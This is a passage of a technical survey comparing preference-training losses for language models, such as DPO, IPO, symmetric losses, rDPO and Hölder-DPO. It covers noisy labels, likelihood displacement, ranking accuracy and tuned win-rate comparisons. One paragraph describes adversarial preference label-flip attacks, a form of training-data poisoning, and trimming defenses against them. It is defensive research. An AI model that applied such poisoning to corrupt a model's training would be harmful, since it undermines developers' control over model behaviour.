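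The equivalence holds if the order of the responses is random, so that a rater's bias towards the first position cancels out, but not in Nishimori and colleagues' motivating case, where a rater favours responses from GPT-4 over those from an older model. Suppose GPT-4's response always comes first, 40 per cent of raters truly prefer it, and errors reverse 40 per cent of the votes against it. The recorded probability that it is preferred is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Flipping the same share of votes, 24 per cent, at random across all raters would have given 0.45. Because the recorded majority favours the wrong response, a model trained with a symmetric loss will learn to prefer that response.

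### Rankings without probabilities

Like the hinge loss, symmetric losses recover which response is preferred but not the probability that it is preferred. However far that probability is above one half, the sigmoid loss is minimised at an infinite margin, and the ramp loss at any margin of 1 or more. In DPO with the sigmoid loss, how far the language model's odds move therefore depends on how long it is trained.

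Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards put responses in the true order, the optimal language model for those rewards has a higher average true reward than the reference model. A correct ranking is therefore enough to guarantee some improvement, but the amount depends on the size of the rewards.

The accompanying ranking theorem is stated too broadly. It includes the log score among the losses it covers and requires only that every pair have some chance of appearing in the data. In the example with A, B and C, a few comparisons between the remaining pairs would satisfy that condition without restoring the order of A and B. The guarantee does hold for the sigmoid and ramp losses, because a single set of widely spaced rewards in the right order brings every pair to its lowest expected loss.

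Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, with the digit as the true reward and labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. They trained a small network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes. When 40 per cent of the labels were reversed, the share of test pairs ranked correctly fell from 89.8 to 58.3 per cent with the log score, from 91.2 to 68.8 with the sigmoid loss, from 92.2 to 70.8 with the ramp loss and from 77.7 to 61.6 with the unhinged loss. A hundred passes give a network ample opportunity to memorise wrong labels, so this experiment tests overfitting as well as the position of the optimum.

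They then trained Llama-3.2-3B for one pass on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1 for every loss. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' responses with reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Loss | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
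| Log score (DPO) | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Smoothed log score | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 5.2 points when 40 per cent of the preferences were flipped, but it already led by 3.0 points when none were. More than half of its advantage may therefore come from something other than resistance to the added flips. Errors already in the data could contribute, as could the different target margins at a shared β. The ramp loss had no advantage on HH at the highest flip rate.

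Models can also be hard to train with symmetric losses. Lemire Paquin and colleagues report that earlier researchers working on image classification found that models trained more slowly with the multi-class sigmoid loss and were prone to underfitting, because its gradient nearly vanishes on examples the model gets badly wrong. The unhinged loss has a constant gradient but no lower bound, so something else must limit the margins. Lemire Paquin and colleagues propose mixtures of the two losses.

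### Correcting the loss with a known flip rate

If the developer knows the flip rate, it is possible to undo the flips' average effect and keep the probabilities. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the log score φ with

[(1 − ε)φ(v) − εφ(−v)] / (1 − 2ε),

where v is the margin of the recorded winner. If the label is correct, which happens with probability 1 − ε, the developer incurs this loss. If it is wrong, v changes sign. In the average of the two cases, the φ(−v) terms cancel, and the coefficient of φ(v) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1. The expected loss on flipped labels therefore equals the ordinary loss on clean ones, for every model. Chowdhury and colleagues call the method robust DPO, or rDPO.

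Label smoothing uses a similar loss, but with a plus sign and no division: (1 − c)φ(v) + cφ(−v), where c is a small constant. Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses this loss, which treats each label as if it recorded a probability of 1 − c instead of 1. For a pair with one vote, this gives the log score a finite target of log((1 − c)/c), or 2.20 when c = 0.1, and so limits overfitting. Smoothing does not undo flips. In terms of the split above, correction multiplies the symmetric part of the loss by 1/(1 − 2ε), which cancels the effect of the flips, whereas smoothing multiplies it by 1 − 2c, which adds to that effect.

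| Training on a pair with p = 0.9 | Factor on the symmetric part | Optimal forecast | Optimal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, clean labels | 1 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Log score, ε = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Smoothed with c = 0.2, ε = 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Corrected, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

For models whose log-probabilities are linear in their parameters, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound implies that correcting for a flip rate of ε with rDPO takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. The factor is 1.6 for a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 for 0.2 and 25 for 0.4.

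Correcting the loss for flipped labels also works badly when a network can memorise individual votes. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's gradient weight on every pair, where ε is the flip rate. This addition is 0.33 at a flip rate of 0.2 and, unlike DPO's weight, does not shrink as the margin grows. With such a network, the corrected loss falls without limit and training keeps raising every margin at a nearly constant rate, including the margins of mislabelled pairs.

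The developer can avoid this by changing the link instead of the loss. If σ(v) is the forecast of the true preference, then ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(v) is the forecast of the recorded label, and the developer can apply the log score to that. Chowdhury and colleagues set this loss aside because its expected value differs from DPO's on clean labels, but its minimiser is still correct. In the example, a strictly proper score is optimised in expectation when the forecast of the recorded label is 0.74, which requires σ(v) = 0.9. Xu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for flip rates that vary between pairs. The loss is also bounded, since the forecast of a recorded label never falls below ε.

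To test rDPO, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They took the first 20 tokens of each review from the IMDb dataset, generated four continuations, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Discarding pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less left 10,000 training pairs, and they flipped 40 per cent of the labels. After 1,000 steps on the flipped labels, rDPO had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. The other methods trained on the flipped labels scored lower, with DPO at 0.88, cDPO at 0.83, IPO at 0.82 and the hinge loss at 0.90.

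Smoothing fell below plain DPO here, as its smaller target margins would suggest. But smoothing helped when Chowdhury and colleagues used the same losses to train separate reward models. Reinforcement learning then reached a mean reward of 0.78 with the log score, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with correction. On Anthropic HH, where they added no flipped labels and assumed a flip rate of 0.1, rDPO improved a Llama-2-7B model's win rate over the starting model's by 51.2 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent for DPO and 39.2 per cent for cDPO.

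Later comparisons have been less favourable to correction. In Nishimori and colleagues' language-model experiments, rDPO did no better than DPO, even with the true flip rate. But the formula in their appendix has a plus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues have a minus. If the code matches the formula, they tested a rescaled version of label smoothing.

### Redescending losses

A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can reduce the influence of labels that look wrong. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, measure this influence with the influence function from robust statistics, which gives the rate at which the fitted parameters change as the first few flipped labels enter clean data. A loss is redescending if the influence of a flipped pair tends to zero as the model becomes more certain that the label is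 wrong. DPO is not redescending because its weight on a contradicted label approaches 1. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that IPO, cDPO, rDPO and another variant called Dr. DPO are not redescending either.

Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, has the loss

−(1 + γ)σ(v)^γ + γσ(v)^(1+γ),

where γ is a positive constant, by default 2. Differentiating with respect to v gives a weight of γ(1 + γ)σ(v)^γ(1 − σ(v))², which vanishes as v becomes very negative.

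At γ = 1 the formula becomes (1 − σ(v))² − 1, which is the Brier score with a logistic link, apart from a constant. This is the Savage loss that Tang and colleagues had tested a year earlier, so that loss was already redescending. At γ = 2, the default, the formula becomes −3σ(v)² + 2σ(v)³. Its values at v and −v always sum to −1, so it is a symmetric loss. Like other symmetric losses, it protects against random flips but cannot recover probabilities. Its weight is as small at a margin of 5 as at −5, so the model also learns little from labels that strongly agree with it.

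Fujisawa and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with 40 per cent of labels reversed and varied γ. They also used the trained model to estimate the flip rate, ε, and to identify wrong labels. They reasoned that if flipped pairs have no influence on the model, it describes only a share 1 − ε of the data, so a scale factor fitted to its probabilities should estimate that share. The pairs with the lowest probabilities are the suspected errors.

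| γ | Mean reward | Estimated flip rate (true rate 0.40) | Suspected errors that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Brier score) | 0.898 | 0.25 | 64% |
| 2 (symmetric) | 0.942 | 0.24 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.31 | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 0.41 | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.44 | 79% |

Replacing the strictly proper Brier score with a symmetric loss raised the mean reward by 0.044 and made detection of wrong labels much more precise. No value of γ gave the best result in every column. Setting γ = 6 gave an accurate flip rate, but a developer would have needed to know the true rate already to choose it for that reason.

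Hölder-DPO beat every other method in this experiment, including rDPO, so rDPO's mean reward must have been below 0.942. Chowdhury and colleagues had reported 0.99 for rDPO on almost the same task. One difference is that Fujisawa and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, compared with about 1.6 for Chowdhury and colleagues. Longer training would give the corrected loss more time to inflate margins on wrong labels. On a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 63.1 per cent with Hölder-DPO, 60.6 with Dr. DPO, 58.0 with DPO and 57.4 with rDPO.

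The method mainly assumes that a model of the clean data would give flipped labels a probability near zero. This is reasonable if nearly all raters agree on every pair. The film-review data came close, because the researchers had removed pairs with similar rewards. So did Golden HH, a version of Anthropic HH with preferred responses from GPT-4, where the method detected wrong labels almost perfectly. The assumption fails when raters genuinely disagree. If p = 0.75 for every pair, a quarter of the labels are minority votes even if nobody has made a mistake, and removing them would teach the model that p = 1.

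Fujisawa and colleagues estimated that about 25 per cent of the labels in the original Anthropic HH dataset are wrong, but this result is hard to interpret. Many of the suspect pairs had prompts that a model ought to refuse, and both responses supplied the information anyway. Raters could easily disagree about which of two such responses is worse. Removing the suspect pairs raised the win rate of every method tested, and DPO trained on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. The filter was therefore useful, but the improvement does not show that the removed labels were errors.

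### When flips depend on the pair

The guarantees for symmetric losses and rDPO assume that errors are equally likely on every pair. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that raters probably make more mistakes when two responses are similar. Uneven error rates affect the remedies differently, as a simple example shows. Half the pairs are close, with p = 0.6 and a flip rate of 0.4, and half are clear, with p = 0.95 and a flip rate of 0.05. The recorded probabilities are then 0.52 and 0.905, and the average flip rate is 0.225.

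Correcting with the average rate turns 0.52 into 0.54, so the close pairs remain almost undecided. It turns 0.905 into 1.24, which is not a valid probability, and the corrected loss for those pairs falls without limit as the margin grows. A symmetric loss still pushes the margin in the right direction for both kinds of pair, because both flip rates are below one half. But the flips change the balance between the pairs, which can change the minimiser for a restricted model. Under the sigmoid loss, the expected gradient from a clear pair is 4.5 times as large as that from a close pair at the same margin when the labels are clean, and about 20 times as large after these flips.

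Xu and colleagues tested several remedies for preference labels whose chance of being flipped depends on features of the responses, such as length. They used a randomly initialised model to score each training pair from these features and reversed the label of every pair that scored above 0.8, adjusting the model to control how many labels they reversed. The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that each method ranked correctly after they reversed 40 per cent of the training labels. ROPO's loss mixes the log score with the sigmoid loss. FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO) is Xu and colleagues' own method.

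| Method | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | Pythia-1B, Golden HH | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9 | 58.6 | 65.0 | 62.1 |
| cDPO | 53.9 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 63.2 |
| rDPO | 47.7 | 56.8 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| ROPO | 54.1 | 62.0 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| FA-DPO | 70.8 | 98.8 | 78.9 | 78.5 |

Without added flips, DPO scored 68.2 and 98.9 per cent in the two Pythia experiments. None of the three remedies that ignore the pair's features gained more than 3.4 points over DPO, and rDPO was worse than DPO in three of the four settings. At the lower flip rate of 20 per cent, rDPO still had a 3 to 4 point advantage on Pythia.

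This test is harsher than realistic labelling difficulty. Xu and colleagues reversed every pair above the threshold and none below it. Labels above the threshold are therefore consistently wrong, and a loss that depends only on the margin cannot distinguish them from correct ones. The experiment shows that gains under random flips can disappear when the errors follow a pattern. However, it did not include the pure sigmoid loss or Hölder-DPO, and it did not make close pairs more error-prone than clear ones, so it leaves open how well symmetric losses handle ordinary mistakes on difficult pairs.

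FA-DPO uses the log score with the adjusted link described above, but a second model estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from features such as the responses' lengths. If the estimated rate exceeds one half, the gradient reverses and training favours the response labelled as the loser. The test suited this method because the flips came from the same kind of model that FA-DPO fits.

Even then, the labels alone do not determine the true preference, because a true preference of p with a flip rate of ε gives the same recorded probability as one of 1 − p with a flip rate of 1 − ε. FA-DPO resolves this by training the flip model first, while the language model's judgments are still mostly right. On Golden HH with 20 per cent flips, accuracy was 97 to 99 per cent with this warm-up and 77 to 85 per cent without it.

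Mislabelling is harder to handle when an attacker chooses which labels to reverse. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the fact that, if log-probabilities are linear in the model's parameters, reversing a label changes DPO's gradient by an amount that does not depend on those parameters. This follows from the log score's symmetric part, −v/2, because a flip adds v to the loss. The proposed methods trim the training objective to limit the damage from a fixed number of flips. In experiments on three preference datasets, trimming worked well against attacks on the most influential labels, and regularisation helped limit the change in the model under a targeted attack. The guarantees cover only the linear case.

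## How differences in the loss reach the model's behaviour

A preference loss sets margins on the pairs in a dataset, but users see only the text the finished model generates. Two losses may produce different margins but lead to the same text, and models may write very differently even when their margins are the same. Much depends on how the developer turns the margins into text.

### Picking the best of several samples

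The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every reward, or applying any other increasing function, doesn't change which response is kept.

Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest reward, so the choice of loss affects it only if it changes how responses are ranked. Losses with different target margins can therefore produce identical text. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher true reward has a better chance against any opponent. The squared loss learns rewards that reflect average chances of winning, so it ranks responses in the same order as the logistic loss, provided that all responses face the same mix of opponents. The two losses can rank responses differently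 when labels are wrong, data are scarce or the model cannot fit the data.

### Training against the rewards

The result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the size of reward gaps as well as their order. The optimal language model's odds of giving one response over another are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β = 1. Let p be the probability that a rater prefers the better response. With the logistic loss, the gap is the log-odds of p, so the optimal model's odds of giving the better response rise from 4 to 99 as p rises from 0.8 to 0.99. With the squared loss, the gap is 2p − 1, so the odds rise only from 1.8 to 2.7.

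The table shows how often the user would receive the better response.

| Use of the rewards | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, log-odds rewards, β = 1 | 80% | 99% |
| KL penalty, 2p − 1 rewards, β = 1 | 65% | 73% |
| KL penalty, 2p − 1 rewards, β = 0.43 | 80% | 91% |
| Best of four samples, either reward | 94% | 94% |

This difference comes from the link, not the scoring rule. The Brier score with a logistic link also leads to odds of 4 and 99, and the log score with a linear link leads to 1.8 and 2.7. Rescaling β offsets part of the difference. Lowering it to 0.43 for the 2p − 1 rewards raises the odds to 4 at p = 0.8, but only to 9.6 at p = 0.99.

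The scoring rule affects the model's behaviour only if it changes the fitted rewards. In the earlier example of three responses with rewards fixed at 2θ, θ and 0, each score gave a different θ. If the three responses are equally likely under the reference model and β = 1, the optimal language model produces the best response 60 per cent of the time with the Brier score, 62 per cent with the log score and 71 per cent with SBA at λ = 0.5. Best-of-four sampling would return it 80 per cent of the time with all three. The fitted rewards are multiples of one another, so a developer could remove the difference by tuning β separately for each score.

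### When both responses become less likely

DPO's margin is calculated from the language model's own probabilities, but it depends only on their ratio. Wills and colleagues point out that a positive margin means only that the odds of the preferred response over the other have risen relative to the reference model. If the preferred response falls from 10 to 4 per cent and the other from 10 to 1 per cent, the odds have quadrupled and the loss has fallen. The 15 percentage points that the two responses lost have gone to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

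In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Researchers had attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule out these causes, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers and then applied DPO. The probability of the preferred word fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell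 from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

This reversal follows from how language models choose words. The model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each word in its vocabulary has a list of the same length, and the word's score is the inner product of the two lists. In a toy version where each list has one number, a word's number might represent how negative the word is. The model can raise the score of "No" relative to "Never" by lowering the hidden number, which favours less negative words. Lowering it by 2 has the following effect.

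| Word | Its number | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | 2 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | −1 | 5% | 76% |

The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 8.5 to 63, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains most. In a real model the lists are long. Razin and colleagues prove that the words that gain most are those whose lists align best with the preferred word's list minus the dispreferred word's. When the two words are similar, that difference may have little to do with the meaning they share.

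For longer responses, similarity can be measured from the model's hidden embeddings, summed across each response. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. When models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different levels of similarity, the preferred responses lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability at the lowest scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict this displacement.

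Displacement can reverse the intended effect of training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two moderately safe models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and the labels favoured refusals over compliance, with a reward model breaking ties. For more than 70 per cent of requests, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusal rates. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well.

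### Why another margin loss rarely helps

Razin and colleagues' analysis covers any convex loss on the difference in log-probabilities that initially falls as the difference grows, including DPO, IPO and SLiC. They saw similar results when they repeated experiments with IPO. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a simple account of why. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small gradient step on one pair changes the log-probabilities at the rates

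preferred response: d_w‖s_w‖² − d_l⟨s_w, s_l⟩

other response: d_w⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − d_l‖s_l‖²

where ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is the inner product of the gradients. The loss enters only through the weights d_w and d_l.

For any loss on DPO's margin, the two weights are equal, because raising one log-probability has the same effect on the margin as lowering the other by the same amount. The preferred response therefore loses probability whenever ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ exceeds ‖s_w‖². Suppose s_w has length 1, s_l has length 1.5 and their inner product is 1.2. With weights of 1, the preferred response's log-probability changes at a rate of −0.2 and the dispreferred response's at −1.05, so both fall while the gap between them grows. Replacing the log score with the Brier score changes the size of these rates but not their signs. IPO can reverse both signs, but only once the margin has passed its target.

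The loss in BPO, Kim and colleagues' Bregman family, depends on the model only through the margin, so by the formula above it also weights the two responses equally. Chen and colleagues, however, place BPO among methods that can treat the two responses separately.

The scoring rule has some indirect influence over a whole dataset, because a training step on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses in other pairs. A loss that gave more weight to pairs with similar responses would probably cause more displacement, though not at the start of training, when all pairs have equal weight.

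In the numerical example, the preferred response would hold steady or gain while the other fell if d_w were between 1.2 and 1.875 times d_l. Methods that score each response separately can reach such ratios. One of them, DIL-BCE, applies the logistic loss to each response's own log-ratio to the reference model. If both log-ratios have fallen to −1, it gives the preferred response a weight of 0.73 and the other a weight of 0.27, which helps the preferred response recover. DIL-BCE and DPO both use the log score, so the difference comes from what each method scores. However, Chen and colleagues found that Higuchi and Suzuki's density-ratio method, which also weights the responses separately, could miss the required range on a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

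Chen and colleagues' own remedy keeps the loss unchanged and rescales the two gradients so that d_w/d_l equals ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, which is 1.5 in the example. With Mistral-7B, this raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. Much of that gain probably came from fixing a failed training run, since the original DPO model scored only 22.7 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, while most other methods scored about 60 per cent. With Qwen2.5-7B, DPO's average rose by only half a point.

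### A penalty on stored responses

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO's loss is equally consistent with RLHF's KL penalty and with a much weaker one that covers only the responses in the dataset. The KL penalty is a sum over responses of π_ref × t log t, where t is the model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Each term is negative when t is below 1. The sum over all responses cannot be negative, because some probabilities must rise when others fall, but the sum over just two stored responses can be. The weaker penalty therefore falls as both responses become less likely, until each reaches 1/e of its reference probability.

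If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as the stored ones, the optimum under the weaker penalty gives each stored response at most 37 per cent of its reference probability. DPO's loss is the same for this problem as for the original one. The proof shows that displacement can occur when the loss is minimised, but not that training must cause it.

Pipano and colleagues also tracked displacement while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes with β = 0.01. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63 per cent kept losing it in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8 per cent of the time after one pass, 45.0 per cent after two and 34.7 per cent after four.

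Their alternative, SquaredPO, keeps the log score and the logistic link but replaces t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. In the resulting margin, each response has its own coefficient, β/t, which grows as the response loses probability. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, only 4.21 per cent kept losing it throughout the rest of training, and the win rate stayed between 50.6 and 51.0 per cent. After one pass, DPO was slightly but not significantly ahead, under settings chosen for DPO.

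Tang and colleagues found that, close to the reference model, every smooth margin loss contains a squared penalty. This penalty also covers only stored responses, so it can differ greatly from the KL divergence. Suppose the reference model gives each of two stored responses a probability of 1 per cent, and training raises both to 49 per cent. The odds between them have not changed, so the squared penalty is zero, while the KL divergence is 3.7.

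Tang and colleagues measured the squared penalty and the KL divergence while training language models to summarise. The two rose together when β was large, but when β was small the squared penalty grew quickly and no longer tracked the KL divergence well. In the region where they agreed best, the squared penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. Both ranges span a factor of 100, with the KL divergence about ten times larger, although Tang and colleagues describe it as varying far more. The pattern was similar for all six losses, with slightly more variation in KL divergence under the logistic loss. A developer who wants to limit drift therefore needs to measure it on generated text, whichever loss is in use.

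### How far trained models are from the optimum

Another way to compare a trained model with its theoretical optimum is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. Ranking a pair correctly is a stricter requirement than a positive margin, which requires only an improvement on the reference model. Wills and colleagues prove that if the expected log loss is within 0.005 of the best possible, the share of raters' preferences that agree with the signs of the margins is within 10 percentage points of its maximum. No such guarantee holds for ranking accuracy.

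*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured ranking accuracy in widely used models of 2023 and 2024. Most scored below 60 per cent on common preference datasets. On one dataset with several votes per pair, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42 per cent of pairs correctly, or 54 per cent after adjusting for length. Perfect training would have given at least 86 per cent on either measure. The models tested fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the accuracy that perfect training would typically give.

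In DPO runs on Anthropic's dialogue data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of its initially wrong rankings by the time its validation loss was lowest. The loss kept falling mainly because the margins grew on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. If the reference model favours the losing response by a log-odds of c, DPO corrects the ranking only when its loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.69 to below 0.13, so the model must assign the recorded preference a probability above 0.88. If only 70 per cent of raters prefer the winner, the optimal model assigns that preference a probability of 0.7 and still ranks the pair wrongly.

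Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, calculate a much lower ideal ranking accuracy for a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With β = 0.1, even the KL-regularised optimum would misrank 45.5 per cent of pairs. The reference model's log-odds between the two responses in a pair had a standard deviation of 47, whereas the rewards shifted them by an average of only 0.20.

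That shift looks too small, because it implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, raters would then have chosen the winner only 50.5 per cent of the time. The rewards were probably on a different scale from log-odds. If 80 per cent of raters preferred each winner, the shift would be 13.9. Assuming the reference log-odds follow a bell curve, about a third of pairs would then remain misranked, compared with about one in seven at 99 per cent agreement. The 2024 estimates of the ideal were higher partly because unanimous votes counted as almost certain preferences, which produces very large shifts.

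With unlimited data and Bradley–Terry preferences, DPO's minimiser is the RLHF optimum whether or not that optimum ranks the responses correctly. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal model ranks every pair correctly is therefore too strong. The two methods give different results when the data contain one vote per pair, because DPO's target margin is then infinite.

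Their experiments do show that the model DPO starts from affects the result. They fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20 to 40 per cent of the dataset, then applied DPO to the rest. The resulting models won 15 to 17 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, after adjusting for length. Subtracting an offset from each pair's margin, while keeping the log score, raised the win rate to 24 to 28 per cent. Like the constant in SimPO, the offset changes the optimum.

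A model with low ranking accuracy does not necessarily write badly. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so a long response usually has a lower probability than a short one, even if it is better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* does not recommend ranking accuracy as a test of quality, and its comparison with win rates supports that caution. Early in DPO training, the two rose together. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. The suggested explanation is that enlarging the margins eventually damages the writing ability that the model acquired in pre-training.

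## Measured differences between losses in language models

Since the loss on held-out pairs can keep improving while a model's writing gets worse, researchers usually compare preference losses by win rate. Two models answer the same prompts, and a judge, normally another language model, picks the better response to each. Win rates depend on the learning rate, the number of training steps and β, as well as the loss. If two losses need different settings, comparing them at the same settings may only show which loss those settings suit.

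### Six losses over a wide range of β

Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by sweeping β for each of their six losses on a summarisation task. The same 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the training pairs and later judged the outputs. They trained small models, with 110 million parameters, for 20,000 steps per run. Every 2,000 steps they measured the model's KL divergence from its starting point and its win rate against a fixed opponent on 256 prompts.

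They then plotted win rate against KL divergence. This makes the losses comparable, because a model can reach the same divergence with a large β and many steps or with a small β and few. The win rate first rose as the model moved away from its starting point and later fell. The curves for the six losses were similar in shape and peaked at similar heights and divergences. But the best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others.

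The exponential loss had a slightly higher peak, but Tang and colleagues caution that the difference might not be statistically significant. With 256 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of up to 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of up to about 6 points either way. The experiment therefore rules out large differences between losses but could have missed a difference of several points.

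Only the logistic loss (log score) and the Savage loss (Brier score) share an optimum at every β, so comparing these two isolates the effect of the scoring rule. Their trade-off curves were similar. One possible reason is that training starts with every margin at zero, so a model trained on one consistent judge's preferences may produce few margins that strongly contradict the judge's labels, which is where the two losses differ most.

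Near the reference model, theory predicts that the logistic loss needs about twice the squared loss's β, not ten times. Part of the gap is probably due to each pair having only one label. With one label, the margin keeps growing under the logistic loss but stops at 1 under the squared loss. A larger β offsets this growth. The hinge loss fits this explanation less well, because its margin also stops at 1 but it allowed more drift than the squared loss at the same large β.

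The best β also depends on how researchers measure performance. For the logistic loss, a β of about 1 gave the best results over all of training, but a β near 10 did best when comparing the 90th percentile of checkpoints at each β.

In a second test, Tang and colleagues trained 700-million-parameter models on the original human labels. A different language model, PaLM 2, judged their summaries against the reference model's on 2,000 examples, with a standard error of only about 1.1 points. Nearly all six losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were again similar. Changing the labels, the judge and the model size moved the best β about as much as changing the loss had in the first test. Tang and colleagues conclude that choosing the right β matters more than choosing the loss.

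### DPO and IPO with separate tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of comparison with larger models and more tasks. They tuned eight preference-training methods, trying at least six values of β and usually three or four learning rates for each, using about 651 GPU-days in total. Within each task, every method started from the same fine-tuned model. The tuning was not perfectly equal. For example, they tried only one learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

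The next table compares DPO and IPO at their best settings. The two methods differ in both scoring rule and link. The Reddit figures are win rates against reference summaries, judged by GPT-4o. The UltraFeedback figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics figures are average accuracies over six sets of problems. IPO's β is twice the value that Gorbatovski and colleagues print, to match the form (v − 1)² used earlier.

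| Model and training data | DPO (%) | IPO (%) | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 91.2 | 91.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 11.4 | 11.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 26.8 | 28.2 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 30.2 | 30.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 32.8 | 32.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The largest gap between losses is 1.4 points, on a benchmark where IPO's own standard error is 0.8. On the Reddit task, each win rate comes from 500 judged summaries, which gives an interval of about 2.5 points either way. Most methods scored above 90 per cent on that task, so there was little room for a better loss to score higher. The mathematics results are just as close, and they don't depend on a judge because the problems have known answers.

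Changing the rule and the link together therefore made no clear difference once each method had its own β. A benefit from one change could have cancelled a harm from the other, but this is unlikely to have happened in all five settings. DPO's best β was one to five times IPO's, which agrees with the direction of Tang and colleagues' result. Comparing the methods at one shared β would often have put one of them at a disadvantage.

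### Scoring responses together or separately

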